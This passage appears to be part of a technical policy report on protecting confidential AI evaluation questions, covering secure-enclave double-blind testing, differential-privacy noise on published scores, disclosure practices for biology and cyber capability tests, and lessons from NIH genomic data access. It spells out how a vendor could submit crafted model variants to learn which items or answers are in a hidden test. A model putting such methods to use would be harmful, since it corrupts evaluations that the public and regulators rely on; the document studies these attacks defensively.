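| Vendor's API, with a no-retention promise | Evaluator and vendor | Vendor | The vendor's promise |
| Weights handed to the evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator and vendor | Its own security |
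| Secure enclave | Evaluator | Vendor | The chip, the cloud company and the code inside the enclave |

### How the enclave protocol works

Trask and colleagues call their method double-blind evaluation, because the vendor cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the model. One party rents an enclave from a cloud company. The renting party can switch the enclave off but has no other advantage. The enclave's chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, which it creates at the start and destroys at the end.

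Before uploading anything, each party checks what software the enclave is running, a step called attestation. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs these fingerprints with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified as genuine. Each party then compares them with the fingerprints of the software it expects. It can compute those by building the software from public source code, or rely on someone else who has. Each party also includes a random number in its request, so that nobody can answer with old signed fingerprints.

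The vendor then uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and its own code, both over encrypted connections. The signed report includes the enclave's public encryption key, so each party knows that its data is going to the enclave it has just checked.

An enclave hides data from the cloud company, but it wouldn't stop the vendor's own code from copying the questions and sending them out. Each party therefore reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both have approved it. Either party can black out sections that contain trade secrets. A program then checks that the hidden sections use only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic, which cannot send data anywhere. The parties can exchange mock versions first to help them write code for a model or test they can't see.

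Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to the party or parties they agreed on, and shuts down.

### The Gemini trial

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial on a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The non-profit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinates the uploads and approvals. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model on prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed before. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also ran a test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

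In AVERI's test, the enclave released the model's full responses instead of a score. Only AVERI could decrypt the responses, which its staff then marked. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and that neither evaluator saw the weights. Trask and colleagues do not report how many prompts AVERI used or how the model performed.

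One of several disclosed weaknesses is that the parties could not inspect all of Gemini's code or restrict it to the approved list, because it contained proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace with open ones. AVERI knew this and accepted it. But code that runs a model has to read the decrypted prompts, so a hidden instruction to copy them would do the most harm there.

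The source code for the enclave's operating system is public, and outside experts have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so outsiders, including AVERI, also could not reproduce individual builds and check that the fingerprints matched.

The trial also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. The method is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against a user. Here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so AVERI depended partly on Google to confirm that Google could not read the prompts. Google would probably have had to deliberately subvert its own security system to read them. The trial therefore protected the prompts well against accidental logging, but less well against a vendor determined to see them.

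Enclave hardware can have flaws. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mention earlier attacks that caused faults in a chip or inferred its secrets from side effects such as timing. The paper describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of confidential material. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

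Trask and colleagues report that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing required, and that the main obstacle in 2026 was still the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Larger models will also need more hardware than the trial's single graphics processor, which had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors (own calculation), with encrypted connections between them.

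Google Cloud and MLCommons already offer a similar system for testing medical AI on patient records without exposing the records or the model's code (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

### Why an enclave still needs noisy scores

An enclave hides the questions during the test, and differential privacy limits what the result reveals afterwards. A confidential test needs both if the vendor runs the model on its own servers and can see the scores.

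Suppose the evaluator runs our 200-item test in a perfect enclave and gives the vendor exact pass rates. The vendor can still check whether a candidate item is in the test by comparing the scores of two versions of its model that differ only in how they answer that item. The attestation would be valid both times, and the evaluator would have approved all the code. Reviewing the code more carefully wouldn't help, because the vendor can put the difference in the weights, which the enclave hides from the evaluator.

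Replacing scores with broad grades does not solve this problem. MLCommons gives an Excellent grade only if fewer than 0.1% of a system's responses are harmful. If the same rule applies to a category of 1,000 prompts, one harmful response is enough to lose the grade. A vendor could submit a chatbot that refuses every prompt except one candidate prompt, which it answers harmfully. Unless the grading went wrong, any grade below Excellent in that category would show that the candidate is in the test (own calculation). Such an attack would be slow because MLCommons doesn't let vendors run the official test on demand, but running the test in an enclave would not prevent it.

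The evaluator could combine the two protections by having its scoring code add the noise, so that the exact score never leaves the enclave. The enclave would have to generate the noise itself, because a vendor that could predict the noise could subtract it.

Someone also has to count the scores, because a vendor could average out the noise by running the same system many times. A new enclave has no record of earlier runs, since the old one's temporary keys are gone. The evaluator can keep count instead, because no test runs without its approval.

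Noise in the score doesn't hide other signs of what happened inside the enclave. A vendor could train its model to write an extremely long answer whenever it receives the candidate, then check how long the test took. The evaluator could prevent this by limiting the length of answers and making every test take the same time.

Trask and colleagues do not mention differential privacy in their account of the Gemini trial, and OpenMined lists it among several established privacy techniques without saying that the trial used it. It would have made little difference to AVERI's test, because the responses went only to AVERI, which already had the prompts. It would matter if AVERI published the scores or gave them to Google. PySyft may offer a convenient place to add it. In the 2024 pilot, every evaluation had an output policy that both parties had to approve, and such a policy could specify how much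 noise to add and how many scores to release.

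## Which bounds carry over to dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI system can help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological attack or a cyberattack. The privacy limits treat each question only as a row of passes and fails, so they apply whatever its subject. But these tests are often short, few outsiders have the questions, and revealing one could do far more damage than an inflated score would.

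### What evaluators publish

AI laboratories and government institutes publish scores from these tests while keeping many of the questions secret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers four tests of practical laboratory knowledge in biology, with 322, 156, 108 and 60 questions, and gives scores to two decimal places. On the 60-question test, which has never been public, Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 questions. OpenAI also gives an adjusted score of 90.00%, or 54 questions, which counts refusals as passes because a model trained to refuse hazardous questions may still know the answers. The difference implies that Astra refused or only partly answered 16 questions (own calculation).

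Anthropic reports some much smaller tests in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.81 on one long virology task and 0.87 on another. On a test of evading DNA-order screening, it met all five marking criteria for one of ten targets.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, used to publish less detail. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Its charts show results relative to human experts and are not meant for comparing particular models. But UK AISI gives the experts' score on the biology set, 38%, so a reader can convert a result 60% higher than the experts' score into a pass rate of about 61% (own calculation).

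UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives average success rates for named models on 70 of the institute's 96 short cyber tasks. It also breaks down the 70 tasks by difficulty: 18 that technical non-experts could typically solve, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and only eight for experts.

CAISI has a private set of 30 malicious cyber requests and another of sensitive biology requests, whose size it does not give. Its published scores vary in precision. It reported DeepSeek V4's score on the non-public PortBench as 44% in May 2026 and as 43.8% in July. If an evaluator relies on rounding to protect its test items, publishing another decimal place later removes some of that protection.

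Published example questions are much rarer than scores. The STREAM standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues asks for one, but Reed and colleagues found none in the three model reports they examined. UK AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. As a compromise, *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, makes public its results by model and by domain, along with descriptions of its 24 core scenarios in which placeholders replace sensitive details.

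### Refusals and shared questions

The bounds on an attack's advantage and on the odds of membership hold only if the evaluator adds enough noise for the scoring rule it uses. Refusals complicate that rule.

OpenAI's adjusted score is easy to protect, because swapping one of n items still moves it by at most 1/n. Publishing the original score too lets one item move both scores, so each needs about 41% more Gaussian noise for the same privacy guarantee (own calculation).

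SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra before its release, uses a riskier rule for some of its tests. According to OpenAI, it leaves out refused questions and reports the share of the remaining questions that the model got right. A vendor could exploit this by submitting a system that refuses everything except one candidate item. The system would score 100% if the candidate is in the test and get no score if it isn't. Enough noise to hide that difference would make the scores useless, so an evaluator that wants a guarantee should always divide the number of correct answers by the total number of items.

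Several organisations also publish scores on the same questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and SecureBio report results on versions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, does too. All these scores draw on the same privacy budget, so if one evaluator adds noise while three others publish exact scores, the noise protects very little.

Government institutes share tests too. NIST describes a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3, in which UK AISI and CAISI used the same preliminary cyber tests as for an earlier model. For a private test, one privacy budget would have to cover both agencies. It would also have to last many years, because evaluators want to compare new systems with old ones. UK AISI chose its 70 cyber tasks to allow such comparisons.

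### Who could hold the questions

The reader's attack is harder on a dangerous-capability test. The reader needs a reference pool and candidate items, and few people have a collection of unpublished questions about biological weapons. Some of OpenAI's newest tests use unpublished laboratory measurements, so at first only the scientists who made those measurements could recognise an item.

Even with both, the reader has to find out which systems pass the candidate, and the public versions of many systems would refuse to answer. Models with published weights are an exception, because anyone can remove their safeguards. If ten of our 30 systems had published weights and the rest refused, the tracing test would catch about 8% of members instead of 10%, at a 5% false-positive rate (own calculation). This assumes that the 30 systems are independent and give repeatable answers.

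But some people do have the questions. For OpenAI's 156-question test, scientists described procedures they had used in their own laboratories and wrote three questions about each. Other experts answered the questions so that OpenAI could compare the model with people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without specialist training worked through sets of 60, 40 and 40 confidential questions after promising not to share them.

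Vendors may also have the questions. The developer of Beam ran 107 VCT questions itself, along with all 100 questions in SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so it has nothing to learn about membership in those two tests. But it could use their questions as a reference pool when attacking another test by the same authors.

A government with its own weapons or biodefence programme could be better placed than other attackers to write questions close to the evaluator's, because its specialists would know which laboratory steps are difficult. A reworded question still produces part of the original's signal. The evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that the attackers it has most reason to fear know too little to approximate its questions. Differential privacy doesn't depend on that assumption.

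### The cost of a short test

Swapping one item can move the score by two percentage points on a 50-item test, compared with half a point on a 200-item test, so shorter tests need more noise. The table applies the earlier formulas to several real tests, assuming pass rates near 50% (own calculation).

| Test | Items | Error from the choice of items | Noise for one score at ε = 1 | Noise in each of 30 scores at μ = 1 |
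|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's virology questions | 322 | 2.8 points | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Our example | 200 | 3.5 points | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 5.0 points | 1.4 points | 5.5 points |
| OpenAI's unpublished questions | 60 | 6.5 points | 2.4 points | 9.1 points |
| A 50-item test | 50 | 7.1 points | 2.8 points | 11 points |
| CAISI's cyber requests | 30 | 9.1 points | 4.7 points | 18 points |
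| UK AISI's expert cyber tasks | 8 | 18 points | 18 points | 68 points |

A single score on 50 items can be published with little loss of accuracy, because its 2.8 points of noise raise the total error only from 7.1 points to 7.6. With thirty scores, each would carry 11 points of noise, which is more than the error from the choice of items. The gap between two systems with a correlation of 0.4 would then typically be wrong by 17 points, compared with 8 without noise. At 30 scores and μ = 1, noise is the larger source of error on any test with fewer than 120 items (own calculation).

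Leaving out the noise is also riskier on a short test. With exact scores from 30 independent systems, the tracing test identifies about 19% of the members of a 50-item test at a 5% false-positive rate, roughly twice the share it identifies on our test. If the systems are correlated and their answers vary from run to run, the figure falls to about 10% (own calculation). A vendor could still learn much more from two exact scores.

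Noise cannot protect a task that has its own published score, as each of Anthropic's two virology tasks does. Swapping the task for another could move the score across the whole scale, so the noise needed at ε = 1 would be larger than the scale. The evaluator has to protect such a task by keeping its description vague and limiting who can submit systems.

### Confirming that a question matters

Anyone who learns that a question is in the test also learns that the evaluator thought it important, and a public description of the test can make that more revealing. For example, OpenAI says its 60 unpublished questions cover all five stages of creating a biological threat and focus on areas where practical knowledge would be a bottleneck.

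Item-level privacy limits this leak if only one question covers a given step. OpenAI's 156-question test has three questions on each of 52 procedures, and an attacker may care more about the procedure than about any one question. Hiding all three questions on a procedure at ε = 1 would take 2.7 points of noise in one score, compared with 0.9 for a single question (own calculation).

### Confirming that an answer is right

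Exact scores can also reveal answers from the answer key. Suppose a vendor has a four-option multiple-choice question and doesn't know which option is right. It submits four versions of its system that differ only in the option they choose for that question. If the question is in our test, the version that chose the right option scores half a point higher than the others. If all four scores are the same, the question isn't in the test.

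An attacker could care more about learning the answer to a question than about whether the question is in the test. OpenAI says some answers to its troubleshooting questions are known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. A vendor could use a score to check a guess without doing the laboratory work, although the answer key records what the question writers believe, which may be wrong. UK AISI's scoring of laboratory procedures has firmer support, because the institute checked it by trying some AI-written procedures in a real laboratory.

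The format of the questions affects how easily a vendor could work out the answers from its scores. VCT questions list between four and ten statements, and a system gets credit only for choosing exactly the right set. Ten statements allow more than 1,000 possible sets, so testing them one at a time would take far too many submissions. A question with a short written answer may have only a few plausible solutions. Long tasks with detailed marks are the most worrying, because a vendor that could submit many versions of a plan would learn which changes the evaluator considered improvements.

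A reader who submits nothing can learn much less. Suppose the reader knows that a question is in our test and has narrowed the answer to two options. Each of 30 independent systems chooses one of the two, and those that choose the right one tend to have slightly higher published scores. By comparing the two groups' scores, the reader could identify the right answer about 65% of the time, versus 50% by guessing (own calculation).

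Differential privacy covers these attacks because an item includes its answer key, so changing the key counts as swapping the item. At ε = 1, someone who considers four answer options equally likely can become at most 48% sure of one of them after seeing a single score (own calculation).

Scores on some tests can't confirm that an answer is correct. CAISI's biology requests measure whether a system complies and how much detail it gives, "not accuracy", so a confident but wrong reply could score as highly as a correct one. Learning that a request is in the test would still show that CAISI regards it as sensitive.

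### When the topic is the secret

A list of the steps that experts worry about could guide someone who has never seen the questions. Noise that protects single items does little to hide such a list, and evaluators reveal part of it themselves. *Beam Model Technical Report* names three groups of viruses covered by the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and explains that experts chose its pathogens for their potential use in weapons. This helps readers understand the score. A specialist would probably learn little from a description this general, but might learn more from a narrower one. UK AISI reveals less in one of its charts, where the task names are anonymized.

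The scores also show which systems are most capable of helping with an attack. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable model with published weights at the time of testing, which means anyone can download and modify it. Attackers can use that finding to choose a model, but defenders can also use it to judge how long they have to prepare, and hiding it would defeat the purpose of publishing the scores.

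The table shows which of these facts item-level privacy protects.

| What an outsider might learn | What it depends on | Does item-level privacy limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A particular question is in the test | One item | Yes |
| A particular answer is in the key | One item | Yes |
| A procedure appears in several questions | A few items | Yes, but less strictly |
| The evaluator is worried about a topic | Many items, and the evaluator's own description | Hardly |
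| One system is more capable than another | The whole test | No |

### Choosing ε when one disclosure could be grave

An evaluator could set ε from an attack's advantage, but advantage gives little weight to rare outcomes, and for a dangerous item the rare outcome may be the one that matters. The definition of differential privacy bounds the probability of such an outcome more directly. If a disaster would follow from the published scores with probability p had the evaluator used a different item, using the dangerous item can raise that probability to at most e^ε · p + δ.

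If the original chance is one in a million, ε = 1 with δ = 0 allows it to rise to 2.7 in a million. Adding a δ of only 0.001 raises that limit to about 1,000 in a million, even though a δ that small hardly affects the limit on an attack's advantage.

The table compares three ways of adding noise to 30 scores (own calculation).

| Noise | Limit on an attack's advantage | A one-in-a-million chance rises to at most | Noise per score, 200 items | Noise per score, 50 items |
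|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, μ = 1 | 38% | 87 in a million | 2.7 points | 11 points |
| Normal, μ = 0.2 | 8% | 2.6 in a million | 14 points | 55 points |
| Laplace, total ε = 1 | 46% | 2.7 in a million | 21 points | 85 points |

Normal noise at μ = 1 is slightly safer than Laplace noise at ε = 1 when measured by advantage, but its limit on the probability of an event that starts at one in a million is more than 30 times higher. In rare cases, scores with normal noise provide much stronger evidence than Laplace noise ever allows, and someone who would act only when nearly certain could wait for such a case.

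These are worst-case limits for a vendor that devotes all 30 submissions to one item. Reaching them would also require the disaster to depend almost entirely on that item. A real attacker still needs materials, skills and time, and would probably gain far less from the scores. But an evaluator can't easily estimate how much less, and can't take the information back.

No row in the table offers strong protection for a 50-item test without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. The evaluator would do better to publish fewer scores or keep the most sensitive questions out of them. If it moves ten of the 50 questions to a separate test and never publishes the results, a single public score on the other 40 needs 3.5 points of noise at ε = 1 instead of 2.8, and the error from the choice of items rises from 7.1 points to 7.9 (own calculation). The published score then contains no information about the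 ten questions, unless the evaluator also publishes a combined score.

VCT already works somewhat like this. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures related laboratory knowledge instead. The public score is therefore less informative about the most dangerous abilities, so somebody still has to test those in private.

### Noise near a risk threshold

Developers compare some scores with thresholds that suggest when a model may need stronger safeguards. Noise can put a published score on the wrong side of a threshold. The table adds the noise needed for 30 scores at μ = 1 to Astra's adjusted results on OpenAI's four laboratory tests (own calculation).

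| Test | Items | Astra's adjusted score | Threshold | Noise | Chance of landing on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 322 | 63.11% | 31% | 1.7 points | Negligible |
| Questions on expert-written procedures | 156 | 63.46% | 36.4% | 3.5 points | Negligible |
| Questions on published procedures | 108 | 45.37% | 54% | 5.1 points | 4% |
| Unpublished multiple-choice questions | 60 | 90.00% | 80% | 9.1 points | 14% |

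At least one of the four published results would contradict the exact score about one time in six, mostly because of the shortest test. The risk would be higher for a score close to its threshold. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of them. Even five points of noise would put that result below the threshold 42% of the time (own calculation).

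A threshold is less precise than it looks, even without added noise. When Anthropic updated its software for running VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. The two models changed places, and Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful. On a test as long as OpenAI's virology set, the noise added for 30 scores would be smaller than either change.

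Developers base their decisions on more than a single score. Anthropic also uses expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. OpenAI calls its thresholds indicative and treats Astra as highly capable in biology as a precaution. A noisy score would therefore rarely change a decision, but it could make the decision harder for outsiders to check.

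### Exact scores for officials

One solution is to give exact scores to the people who make decisions and noisy scores to everyone else. Reed and colleagues note that some developers already share more with government institutes than with the public. For a 50-item test with 30 published scores, the scores officials see would have an error of 7.1 points from the choice of items, while the public scores would have a total error of 13 points from the choice of items and the added noise (own calculation).

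The exact scores don't weaken the guarantee for the public table as long as they stay secret. But that depends on the officials who receive them, and differential privacy can't limit what a leaked exact score reveals. If 20 officials each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the scores, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% (own calculation). The evaluator should therefore keep the list of recipients short and give each official only the exact scores they need.

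The decision can also leak information. Suppose a regulator delays every system that passes more than 100 of our 200 items, and announces each delay. A vendor makes small changes to its system until the decision flips, which lets it find a version that passes exactly 100. It then makes that version also pass a candidate item that it used to fail. A delay would show that the candidate is in the test, even if the public scores are very noisy. The regulator could prevent this by applying the rule to a noisy score and counting each decision towards the privacy budget. Basing the decision on other evidence as well would make the attack less reliable, but wouldn't guarantee privacy.

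The vendor is the hardest case because it will want to see the score that delayed its product. If it gets exact scores for repeated submissions, it can use them to check whether candidate items are in the confidential test. A secure enclave, like the one Trask and colleagues used, could send the exact score only to the officials and a noisy one to the vendor. If the vendor disputes the decision, an independent reviewer could then examine the exact result.

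None of this applies to a developer that tests its own model, because it already has the questions and answers. Its published scores mainly risk exposing the questions to readers, but readers learn little from exact scores on a long test. Adding noise to scores is most useful for a government institute that tests systems from many outside vendors on the same secret questions.

The public also needs a reason to trust a noisy score. The evaluator can publish the amount of noise it used without weakening the guarantee, as long as it keeps the random draws secret. When Reed and colleagues assessed model reports, they accepted the omission of sensitive information if a third party vouched for it. A similar reviewer could confirm that the evaluator generated the noise properly and that the exact score supported the evaluator's conclusion.

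Instead of a noisy percentage, the evaluator could publish a broad band, such as "similar to experts". It should choose the band from the noisy score, because a band based on the exact score has the same weakness as rounding. Suppose a 50-item test uses bands 25 points wide, and a system's true score is in the middle of one. The system would be put in the wrong band about 0.2% of the time with one published score at ε = 1, and about a quarter of the time with 30 scores at μ = 1 (own calculation). A band is easier to read than a noisy percentage, but it doesn't reduce the noise.

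Combining several tests into one score can reduce the noise needed. CAISI publishes an overall capability score that draws on public and private benchmarks in five fields. Suppose a 50-item private test made up a tenth of a simple average. Swapping one of its items would move the average by at most 0.2 points, so 30 published averages would need only 1.1 points of noise each at μ = 1 (own calculation). CAISI uses a more complicated statistical model, so it would have to work out how far one item could move its overall score. It would also have to stop publishing the exact private-test scores that it currently lists beside the overall score.

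## How much evaluators should publish

Medical researchers had to make a similar decision after Homer and colleagues showed that averages can reveal who took part in a genetic study. The US National Institutes of Health removed public access to such averages in 2008, restored it for most of them in 2018 and proposed new rules in 2025.

### How NIH closed and reopened its statistics

Before August 2008, anyone could download summary statistics from NIH's databases, such as how common each genetic variant was among patients, but researchers had to apply for individual DNA records. NIH then required applications for the summary statistics too. According to NIH (2008), an attacker would first need a person's results at 10,000 or more markers, and the agency knew of nobody who had used the method against its data. It restricted access anyway because a match could show that someone was in a study's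 patient group and so reveal a diagnosis. The Broad Institute in the US and the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England withdrew similar data.

NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) also mentions two ways to publish less instead of nothing: reporting the evidence on each marker in broad categories, or giving fuller statistics for far fewer markers. An evaluator could likewise replace scores with bands or publish scores for fewer systems.

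Restricting access to the statistics made them harder to use and did not clearly make participants safer. NHGRI's *Workshop on Sharing Aggregate Genomic Data* (2016), a report from NIH's genome institute, notes that researchers who wanted only averages also had to obtain the individual records, which increased the risk of a leak. Far more researchers used open sources. ExAC, an open database of variant frequencies, had about 75,000 page views a week, whereas NIH (2018) counted 42,292 approved requests for controlled data in total.

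NIH reopened access to most of the statistics in November 2018. Green explained in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that the statistics help researchers find the variants behind a disease, and that journals had kept publishing similar figures. NIH still knew of no case, apart from researchers' demonstrations, in which an attacker had matched someone to a study this way. That is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a successful attacker would have little reason to announce it. The workshop argued more convincingly that an attacker must already have the person's DNA record, which may reveal more about their health than the study would.

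The institution that submits the data, not NIH, decides which studies are too sensitive to reopen (NIH, 2019). It might restrict a study of an isolated population or a stigmatised condition. Researchers can then get the summary statistics only by applying for the individual records. NIH opened the statistics for existing studies unless the institution objected or asked for more time by 1 May 2019.

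In December 2025, NIH proposed a stricter general rule that would require controlled access for genomic data and ten other kinds of data about people (NIH, 2025). The main exception would be for data whose participants had explicitly agreed to open sharing, if their institution also judged the risk very low. One motive is national security, since the US government wants to keep large collections of Americans' data away from certain countries. The draft does not settle how to treat summary statistics, but NIH says it may list them in later guidance as typically not needing controlled access.

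NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 responses. In one, Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that scientists with fewer resources could not easily meet the security requirements. The University of California system supported the draft's aims but asked for substantial clarification. NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy by early December 2026.

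### Where the comparison fails

A table of AI scores gives a reader much less information for inferring membership than genetic statistics do, because it has far fewer systems per item than a genetic study has markers per person. If NIH was right to reopen access to its genetic statistics, an evaluator has a stronger case than NIH did for publishing a single table.

But a vendor can submit a system designed to single out one test item, while people who read NIH's published data had no way to submit a new marker that would single out a participant. A vendor also has more to gain, because confirming 20 questions can help it raise its score, and few people would profit from learning that a stranger joined a medical study. The absence of known misuse in genetics should therefore not much reassure an evaluator that accepts repeated submissions.

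Consent is also different. A leak from a genetic study would harm its participants, but they agreed to take part, and most experts at the 2016 workshop thought this covered publishing the summary results. A leak from an AI test harms members of the public, who may rely on an inflated score or suffer an attack that a hazardous item made easier. They never agreed to that risk, and the evaluator can't agree to it on their behalf.

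This makes NIH's way of deciding what is sensitive a poor model for AI tests. A hospital that restricts a study is protecting its participants, while an evaluator that calls its test sensitive may be protecting the public but is also protecting itself from criticism of the test. The evaluator should publish its criteria for secrecy and let an outside reviewer see the restricted material.

An evaluator does have one advantage, which is that it can replace an exposed question. A person can't replace their DNA.

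### Releasing results item by item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should normally publish each item, the test conditions, and every system's response and the mark it received, as far as law and ethics allow. The main reason is that an average score can hide faults in a test.

The paper checks questions from MMLU, a public test of knowledge in many subjects, by comparing 66 models' results on each question with their results on the rest. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound question. The correlation was 0.84 on one question, but close to zero or negative on others. Questions with such low correlations may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. MMLU-Pro, a harder version that experts had reviewed, also had some of these questions, but a smaller share.

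The paper also reports a fault in a test of simple deduction in the bAbI collection. In one question, models are told that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, and must answer "mouse" when asked what Emily fears. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models passed them, the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The scores therefore depended partly on which animals each model tended to name.

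Our evaluator would learn less from the first of these checks because it works best when the systems differ widely in strength, and all 30 of ours score near 50%. Chance would also typically move a correlation across 30 systems by about 0.19 (own calculation). Reviewers who can read the questions and the answer key would find many faults more directly.

Publishing item-level results would not keep the test confidential, even without the questions. Suppose our evaluator released 200 unlabelled rows, each showing which of the 30 systems passed one item. An attacker could run a candidate item on the same systems and look for a matching row. There are about a billion possible rows, so if the systems are independent and give repeatable answers, a candidate that isn't in the test would match one of the 200 by chance about once in five million tries (own calculation). If the systems' results are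 correlated, some rows, such as 30 passes, would be common, but an attacker could still identify an item from an unusual row.

The paper addresses the objection that released questions will end up in training data. It argues that developers can filter out questions they know about, and that outsiders can check the released responses for signs of cheating. This helps honest developers avoid training on a question by accident, but a dishonest developer could use the release to train for the test.

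For tests that need protection, the paper proposes three kinds of limited release. An evaluator could hold back some items for later testing, give others only to researchers who register and accept conditions, or publish items after a fixed delay, such as one round of evaluation. By the paper's own account, nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards would work.

Experience in genetics suggests that registration would need real checks. Many participants in the 2016 workshop thought a username and password would offer only superficial protection, because they don't prove who the user is. For controlled access, NIH's 2025 draft requires someone to verify each applicant's identity and review the request before releasing any data, so registration alone does not qualify. A fixed delay suits ordinary questions, which lose their value once the evaluator stops using them, but a question about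 making a weapon may be just as dangerous a year later.

### Private questions and public design

Truong and colleagues argue for keeping a test's content private and making its design public. They use "content" to mean the questions, the answer key and the rules for marking answers and combining the marks, and "design" to mean what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

The main precedent for evaluators is the SAT. Its questions are confidential, but the College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the test is useful without seeing the questions.

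The company Scale AI keeps the questions behind its SEAL rankings secret and gives only broad descriptions of the tasks. It also sells training data to AI developers, so its customers could do better on SEAL because their training data resembles the test, and outsiders know too little to tell whether this has happened. At the other extreme, Stanford publishes nearly everything about its HELM benchmark, including the questions. This lets researchers check the results, but it also lets developers train on the questions.

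Truong and colleagues also give an economic argument for making scores partly random. They cite theoretical work by Braverman and Garg, who found that the best balance between accurate scores and effort wasted on gaming requires some randomness. Truong and colleagues consider a hidden test that changes, so the same model can get a different score each time. Noise added for privacy also makes scores vary, so it might discourage gaming too.

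A more recent simulation suggests that secrecy does not always make scores more useful. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) modelled six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. They measured the gap between each benchmark score and how well the system served the customers whose needs the benchmark matched most closely. Keeping part of each benchmark private narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation uses many invented quantities, and they intend it to suggest hypotheses, not to predict what real companies will do.

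The rule of publishing a test's design and withholding its content needs two exceptions for a confidential test with noisy scores. The evaluator can publish its marking rules, because readers need them to interpret the scores and the privacy bound doesn't depend on hiding them. But the evaluator may need to keep part of the design of a dangerous-capability test private, because a full description could list the steps that experts worry about.

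### Using each question once

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, compare AI testing with supervised exams. In their ideal test, the evaluator writes the questions before the models come out, tests every model at the same time and never uses the questions again. The evaluator then publishes the questions so that others can check the marking.

Using each question in only one exam would make membership inference nearly useless to a vendor, because the evaluator would have retired a question by the time the vendor confirmed it was on the exam. Single use also limits the damage when the evaluator has to send questions to a vendor's server, since a stored copy doesn't help with the next exam. Retired questions would give attackers a good reference pool, but a reader with 30 scores would gain little from it.

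The drawback of using a new test each round is the constant need for new questions. At NIST's pace of one submission every four months, our evaluator would need 600 a year. Systems from different rounds would also be harder to compare. When two systems take the same test, the measured gap between their scores has a typical error of 3.9 points. The error rises to 5.0 points if they take different tests, even if both tests are equally hard on average. This is close to the 5.5-point error from reusing one test and adding enough noise to protect 30 scores (all own calculations).

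PeerBench, a prototype built by Wohnig and colleagues, gives up part of the ideal. It can test a model as soon as its developer submits it, so a newer model may be given questions that the same developer's earlier model was given, and the developer could have stored and trained on them. The designers also plan rounds in which every registered model takes the same test at once, but developers would have to wait for a round.

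As a check on the evaluator, PeerBench requires question writers to register a digital fingerprint of their questions and marking rules in advance. When PeerBench later publishes the questions, anyone can confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results. An evaluator that never publishes its test could still use fingerprints by showing the questions only to a reviewer. But it should mix a secret random number into each fingerprint. Otherwise anyone with the exact text of a candidate question could compute its fingerprint, look for it in the list, and learn for certain whether the question is in the test.

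An evaluator could still use each hazardous question only once but drop the promise to publish. Outsiders would then have to rely on the reviewer.

### Comparing the options

Publishing noisier or coarser results makes little difference to what a reader can learn about individual items. With 30 independent systems, adding 2.7 points of noise to each score lowers the share of members that the tracing test catches from about 10% to about 9%. The share is also about 9% if the evaluator publishes only pass or fail and the pass mark is 50%, the score expected of every system (own calculation). A fail still shows that a system did worse than expected, which is most of the information the tracing test uses.

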